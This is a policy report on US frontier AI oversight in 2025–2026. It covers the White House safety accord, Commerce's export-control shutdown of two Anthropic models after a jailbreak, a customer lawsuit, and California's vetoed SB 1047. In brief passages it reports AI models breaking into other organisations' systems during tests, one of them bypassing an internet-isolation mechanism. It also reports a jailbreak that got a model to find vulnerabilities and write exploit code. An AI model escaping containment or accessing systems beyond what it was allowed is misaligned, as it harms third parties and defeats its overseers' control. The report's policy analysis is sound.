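The June order assigned the benchmarks to national security agencies and gave NIST's director a consulting role, although CAISI had most of the government's experience in testing commercial models. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to play a meaningful part in the reviews. An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that CAISI was in poor shape to do so by November.

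The centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's preferred term for AI. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It had no permanent head. The department had hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Other staff had also left.

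The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may benefit from a competent government tester, because the tester can use classified knowledge that the company lacks to look for national security risks, and its approval reassures customers.

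Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre, told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether anyone had softened a finding because the centre no longer publishes any. The Associated Press compared the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. The centre only runs tests, and only when a developer gives it access to a model.

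### The accord of 29 September 2026

Over the summer several developers admitted that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests. Trump responded on 29 September by signing another promise with six executives, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were the chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not sign the accord.

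Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
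2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three and sees that problems get fixed.

Banks and listed companies use much the same structure for financial risk, and it makes sense. Its weak point is the wording of the third layer, under which auditors check whether controls operate "as intended", meaning as the company itself intended. A company that intends to run a cursory test for biological risks, and does so, passes the audit. A company can also adopt all four layers without committing to publish its audits or send them to the government, and without specifying what would make an auditor independent of the company paying it.

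The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and the text acknowledges that it may one day make sense to turn the steps into law. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that several of the steps were already company practice.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He proposed a board of about ten people to oversee the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The following Sunday, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The Associated Press found that by early November his administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies.

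Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, called the accord a start, as did fellow signatory Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development. But Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress is stuck. House Speaker Mike Johnson said at the meeting that technology had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

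### When a voluntary agreement constrains a company

None of these arrangements is binding in the sense used here, since nobody can penalise a company for leaving them, but they might still change what companies do. The best evidence comes from late June 2026, when OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small number of trusted partners at the government's request. Officials approved access case by case, according to 高. No licensing rule existed, and the order signed that month had expressly ruled one out. But about two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used an export control directive to cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models, so OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a developer whose model worried officials. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a system of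 soft compliance. She thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

Government business is another source of pressure. TechTarget warned that joining the June framework might become an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts, and the Pentagon had recently made deals with major technology firms. Even without a legal duty, a company may hesitate to displease a large customer. This is still a prediction, and nobody has shown that a developer lost a contract for refusing a test.

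Voluntary practice can also become a legal standard. If an AI system causes harm and the victims sue for negligence, a court will ask whether the developer took reasonable care, and its competitors' routine practices are evidence of what is reasonable. Once five developers submit their models for testing and hire outside auditors, a sixth that does neither looks careless. Ropes & Gray expects something like this to happen with the June framework. OpenAI already faces a class action over an incident in which one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lawsuits come only after the damage, though, which is a weakness when an incident could kill dozens of people.

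Companies may also behave well to keep legislators from acting. BGR reports a general fear in the industry that voluntary measures will become mandatory, which gives companies some reason to make the voluntary measures work. The threat of federal legislation was not very credible in September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord Trump promised he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and would not support calls for guardrails. The states were a more serious threat because three had already enacted laws.

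The evidence against relying on voluntary promises is fairly damaging. Companies had been promising since 2023 to test their models carefully and secure them, but in 2026 their models broke out of test environments. OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an internal team is supposed to make sure the company fixes such problems, but by the Times's account, nobody made OpenAI's executives listen to the staff who had raised them.

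These failures don't prove that the promises had no effect, since the companies might have been more careless without them. But it is hard to credit the promises with much when they mostly describe what companies already do. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had previously taken or promised some of the steps in the accord. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The accord's supporters hope for this kind of restraint, but lawsuits and bad publicity had already given OpenAI reasons for caution before it signed.

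Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted the wisdom of putting so much faith in self-policing, because the consequences of incidents will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risk. Competition is especially a problem for voluntary agreements, because a company that spends an extra month on tests falls a month behind any rival that doesn't, and the accord gives it no way to hold the rival to the same standard.

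The evidence suggests that officials can get a lot from a company when they want something specific, such as early access to one model or a smaller first release, and have some other power to fall back on. With OpenAI in June, that power was export control law, which officials can use without anyone's consent. They have much less influence over how carefully a company tests its models from week to week. They seldom see that testing, and checking it takes a well-staffed agency. The pressure also works only while officials choose to apply it, and they can apply it for purposes other than safety. Davis Wright Tremaine raises the possibility that the government will use its review period to extract concessions from developers.

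## Federal orders to single companies

The federal government has also intervened directly in frontier AI. On the evening of 12 June 2026, without any vote in Congress, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide within hours. By comparison, under SB 53, California's attorney general would have to sue and could win at most a fine.

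### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, three days earlier. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people using it for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to an official, the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the models and wrote the letter when that failed.

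The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs an export licence for named items. Anthropic would need a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Reuters saw a copy, and its report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), quotes a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". A customer later said in a court complaint that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

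Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It thought that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

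### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

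Anthropic's comparison is fairly persuasive about what Amazon's researchers found. It does not show what a more determined attacker might have got out of the model, and Anthropic itself considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. But the government has not published evidence that the technique unlocked more than the researchers found.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who did the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The company does not say when they reached that view, so it may have been only after the order.

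### The exemptions and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

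Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's figures, it blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for its releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models, as well as dedicated staff and computing power for their tests.

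The order produced a specific change to a safeguard in under three weeks, which is more than anyone has publicly shown for the voluntary testing agreements. But only another set of promises remained after Commerce lifted the controls.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, a regulation at 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets the Bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if the Bureau sees an unacceptable risk that the items will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

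Neither provision fits the order well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order also applied to a Canadian in Toronto and a French engineer in San Francisco. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to fear diversion, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that is-informed letters usually concern specific buyers, often of chips or chipmaking equipment bound for China.

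The statute also sets out an interagency and public notice process, in section 4817(b)(2). In an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. One of the Republicans was Jay Obernolte, who had earlier accused the Biden administration of stretching the Defense Production Act. Kessler said at the July hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not need one.

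### Why remote access was a new kind of export

It was also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A person using Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Export law also treats some transfers inside the United States as "deemed exports" to the recipient's home country, but only when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national.

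The Bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its underlying technology or source code, was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the Bureau's website at the end of June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

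Commerce could have replied that access gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on millions of Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The regulations do not treat giving a foreign national a program's object code (the form a computer runs) as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model from its answers probably does not make access to the model a deemed export.

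Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might themselves be technology, and a model's answers clearly reach the user. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, and he did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

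Weights are a much easier case, since anyone who receives them has received the model itself. A control on weights alone would have been more likely to survive a court challenge, but it would not have changed ordinary users' access. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a general rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights under export control and capped chip exports by country. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it stifled innovation, and would not enforce it in the meantime. Thirteen months later the department was restricting access to the models themselves, which the Diffusion Rule had not done.

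### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It was building Fable 5 into its products, and it sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Because some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, it lost access to the model under the order's own terms as well as through the general shutdown.

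Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. It also invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). That act protects the free flow of "informational materials", and Legion claimed that Fable's answers qualify. The company asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

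Anthropic did not join the suit. It was still negotiating with the department, and it told reporters who asked about the case that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which gave the company most of what it wanted. No reported ruling settles whether remote access to a model is an export, so Commerce could claim again that it is. A short-lived order is hard to test in court because the government can withdraw it before a judge decides.

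### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI began its restricted release of GPT-5.6 on the day of Lutnick's second letter. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy had reportedly raised concerns (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). OpenAI had received a request, but no letter or penalty is known to have backed it.

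In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, did not cross the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety framework. The company complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. It objected to making the process a long-term default, saying that the process kept good tools from people defending computer systems.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward when the June executive order was voluntary. Kessler made the link to export controls fairly plain when he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was describing the order to Anthropic as a warning to the rest of the industry.

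### What a rule would have added

The June order was binding in this report's sense, since Anthropic faced prosecution if it disobeyed. But other developers could not tell from it what they had to do. Lutnick did not publish a capability threshold, and models that could reproduce the Amazon findings stayed on the market. Anthropic got no hearing beforehand and no criteria for getting its models back. The order did not apply to the next powerful model from Anthropic or anyone else.

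Lutnick's order was also poorly suited to catastrophic risk because it targeted foreigners' access, whereas SB 53 focuses on the scale of the harm, whoever causes it. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British government safety tester could not.

For comparison, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule in November on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres outside China, described in its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It does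 not cover access to models. "Significant" leaves some room for argument, but a data centre operator can get a fair idea from the rule of whether it applies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the Bureau published it, so a general rule need not wait for months of public comment.

### Whether discretion suits a fast-moving danger

Lutnick's defenders can fairly say that nobody could have written a rule for this jailbreak in advance. Amazon's researchers found it in a model that had already gone through thousands of hours of testing. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A short emergency order suits that purpose. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

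This is a good argument for letting officials act on the first evening, but a much weaker one for keeping the evidence and criteria from the public for the next two weeks. A statute could let officials block a model immediately and then require them to give reasons, meet a deadline and go before a judge. Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is fair and transparent, and some proposed federal bills would create such a power. Mayer Brown suggests that even without Congress, the Commerce Department could use an existing holding category in its export control list to publish the technical features that worry officials.

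Speed also depends on the kind of model. Anthropic could switch both models off in an evening because they ran on its servers, which served as a physical chokepoint. The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where such chokepoints exist, and that objection holds for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

Federal officials have also used their power over a single company for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its Claude models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. A federal judge in California ruled in August that this was illegal punishment for criticising the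 government (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different statute, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Hegseth celebrated the June export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. His comment does not show why Lutnick acted, but without published criteria Commerce could do little to rebut the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic again.

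## A duty to prevent harm: California's SB 1047 and its veto

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced that February. The bill would have made developers legally responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and it would have let a judge block the release of a dangerous model. Biden's order, by contrast, required developers to describe dangers to the government, and SB 53, Wiener's later and milder law, requires them to publish their safety plans. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024.

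### Which models and harms the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that much computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model also took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

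The cost test would have mattered more over time. At the chip speed in the European Commission's example, 10^26 operations take about 57 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost $100 million at roughly $1.75 an hour. If cloud prices fell below that, a developer could use more than 10^26 operations before the law applied. A state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year from 2027, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. The cost test therefore gave some protection against covering more and more models as computing got cheaper, but it also meant the bill could not cover a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous.

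SB 1047 covered harms similar to those in SB 53. Its "critical harms" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that committed what would be a serious crime with little human oversight. The bill added "other grave harms" of comparable severity and did not define mass casualties, so a court would have had to decide what each term covered.

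### What developers had to do

Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms, and put senior staff in charge of following it. The bill also required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

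The developer then had to assess whether the finished model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally except to train or evaluate it. This ban was the core of the bill, and neither Biden's order nor the voluntary agreements contained a comparable enforceable ban.

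Reasonable care, an old standard in negligence law, means taking the precautions that a reasonable person would take, so a developer could have met the standard and still suffered a disaster. The bill required courts to consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A company that tested much less than its rivals would have been in a weak position in court.

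Other duties were meant to expose failures early. From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance that included an estimate of the risk that the company's protocol was inadequate. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general, including stolen weights and critical failures of a model's controls. The break-ins by AI models during tests in the summer of 2026 might well have counted as reportable incidents.

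The bill also covered companies that rent out computing power. The operator of a large cluster, defined by the same networking speed and capacity as in Biden's order, would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. It would also have had to record how the customer paid, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was renting.

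According to experts cited by CSIS, even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Negotiators of the EU AI Act never considered a mandatory shutdown power or duties for compute providers.

### The attorney general's power to sue

SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages.

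However, these large penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its annual audit but caused none of these would have faced no fine. But a cloud company that failed to check its customers could have been fined up to $50,000 for a first violation, even if no harm resulted.

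The attorney general's main tool against a developer that had not yet hurt anyone would have been an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. He would have had to persuade a judge, which would have made this power slower than Lutnick's but much easier to contest. The developer would have known the legal standard in advance and had a chance to answer the evidence.

### How amendments narrowed the bill

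Wiener had started with a stronger bill. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed in April would have created the Frontier Model Division, a state body to oversee the development of powerful models. In June he limited the bill to very large models, clarified who was liable for modified versions, and responded to complaints that open-source developers could not shut down copies they no longer controlled, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*.

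The largest changes came on 15 August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments limited civil penalties to violations that had caused or threatened harm. Wiener also removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency would update the compute thresholds, issue safety guidance and write rules for auditors, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

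An earlier version of the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The amendments replaced this with "reasonable care," which sounds less like a guarantee. Wiener also removed the threat of perjury charges for false certifications. Other amendments made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their protocols and audit reports and by making the rules for auditors binding.

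The final text still allowed injunctions before a catastrophe, so KQED's *California Blinks* went too far in reporting that Wiener had cut the attorney general's power to sue beforehand over negligent safety practices. Calvin points out that California courts grant injunctions only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. That is a strict test, but a model likely to help somebody build a biological weapon would presumably have met it. The scientist and author Gary Marcus told KQED that the watered-down bill had mainly symbolic value, which was true of the fines for paperwork but not of the ban on releasing dangerous models.

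### The votes, and who stood where

The Senate passed the original bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved it by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. Although the bill had become weaker, opposition in the Senate had grown, probably because the industry campaigned against it over the summer.

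Anthropic was the large developer most favourable to the bill. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and he accepted many but not all of its proposals. In its letter to Newsom of 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its drawbacks, but that it was not certain. It liked the requirement that companies have a safety protocol and tell the truth about it, since nothing then stopped them from misleading the public about their tests. It also thought tying liability to the quality of the protocol would give companies a reason to write a good one.

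Anthropic's reservations concerned the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred, the unclear role of the auditors, and smaller matters such as the short deadline for reporting incidents. It accepted that the federal government might in theory be the right body to address these risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years, and twenty months later its Mythos model alarmed federal officials.

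OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter the same day, mainly because the state would enforce it rather than the federal government. It argued that weapons risks were a national security matter, that federal agencies had the expertise, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

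OpenAI's letter offered little as a federal alternative. It cited Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked five months later, and the voluntary commitments of 2023. It also named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. These would have backed the AI Safety Institute, expanded access to computing for research and funded AI education, but as the letter describes them, none would have imposed a safety duty on developers.

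Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to developing and deploying AI, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Wiener counted the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the most vocal opponents. An industry coalition based its objections on the principle that the law should regulate the misuse of models, not their development, in a letter published by NetChoice (2024). Regulating misuse works if the state can find and deter the person misusing the model, which is harder when that person is abroad or willing to die in the attack.

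Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a more specific worry about open-source software. Its president, Mark Surman, said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) that a developer could test a model properly and still be liable after someone else modified it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another sponsor, answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. But stripping the safeguards from an open model costs far less than that, and under the bill the original developer was expected to have considered that possibility. Surman was right that this would have burdened open models more. Whether that was a defect depends on whether a developer should publish weights that are dangerous once someone removes the safeguards.

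### Democrats in Congress against a Democratic bill

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, took the unusual step of asking Newsom to veto a state bill. They wrote on 15 August that methods for testing AI risks were at an early stage and that the bill neglected existing harms such as deepfakes. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again four days later, after the amendments, praising the new public reporting and the protections for whistleblowers but still opposing the bill.

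Their second letter makes the better case for leaving the matter to Washington, because they were not hostile to state power in general and had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption. They thought this subject was different because the federal interest was substantial and any international agreement would have to come from the federal government. They also argued that the way to stop biological and chemical weapons was to control the physical materials, and that a California law could not stop someone from publishing a model in another state.

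Gandhi replied that Congress could override the bill by passing its own law. He also noted that SB 1047 would apply to every company doing business in California. That answers the point about other states for Google or Meta, which would be very unlikely to give up the California market, but not for a foreign laboratory that posts its model weights online and sells nothing there. The argument about physical materials also doesn't cover a cyberattack on a power grid, which requires no such materials.

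Lofgren's committee had recently advanced nine AI bills, but KQED found that no bill as broad as SB 1047 had left any committee in Congress. Ami Bera, one of the eight, was still looking for a federal solution when he questioned Kessler in July 2026.

### The researchers

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it did not require a licence. More than 120 employees of frontier AI companies also backed the bill, according to a joint statement by its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

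Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) notes that prominent AI researchers opposed the bill. Several Stanford professors whom Wiener met also opposed it. Lofgren and Eshoo cited the linguist Emily Bender, whose testimony to Congress in 2023 they read as contradicting many of the bill's assumptions. They also cited research disputing that language models suddenly gain new abilities as they grow.

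Part of the dispute was over what lawmakers should do while the science was unsettled. Lofgren took the lack of reliable tests as a reason to wait. Gandhi thought a legal duty would push companies to develop better tests, and pointed out that leading companies had already promised the White House they would test their models.

### Newsom's reasons and the sponsors' replies

Newsom (2024) made three main arguments in his veto message. The first was that the bill's size threshold could give people a "false sense of security", because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

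Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Gandhi had already argued in August that SB 1047 should not be the only AI law. Newsom was right that the bill would miss a small dangerous model, and the fixed dollar amounts made this hard to correct. But the remedy is to cover more models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered as well. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also targets the largest models.

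Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone deployed it in a high-risk setting or used it for critical decisions. Regulating AI by its use is sensible for software that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, but it suits catastrophic misuse poorly because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot at home. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to commit the harms the bill covered, and that the question was whether large models would make it easier for them.

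Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their abilities. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, because scientists had helped write it. He also complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while the legislature could still act on them. Newsom's position was awkward because he agreed in the same message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Before a catastrophe happens, evidence of the risk must come from tests and forecasts, and SB 1047 would have required developers to run many of those tests.

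Newsom left open the option of a different state law and did not base his veto on the argument that regulation belonged to Washington. He rejected the view that California had no role in the national security side of AI, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. Lofgren nevertheless welcomed the veto and repeated that the issue was federal (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)). So California's first attempt failed because of the bill's content and the politics of governing a state with a large AI industry.

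### The expert report and the turn to disclosure

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to advise on what that law might contain. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June. The report took no position on any particular bill.

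They came closer to Wiener than to the veto message on two points. They wrote that evidence for policy includes simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They described thresholds based on computing power as imperfect but often necessary, and advised lawmakers to make them easy to revise. By then the evidence of danger had grown. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test.

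But the group recommended a different kind of law. SB 1047 would have required developers to take enough care and to pay if they did not. The group's main chapters cover transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblowers, the reporting of harmful incidents, and thresholds, under the motto "trust but verify", but not liability. If officials did not know enough to set safety standards, they could at least require companies to disclose what the companies knew. In a 2024 index, developers scored an average of only 31% for openness about how they reduced risks.

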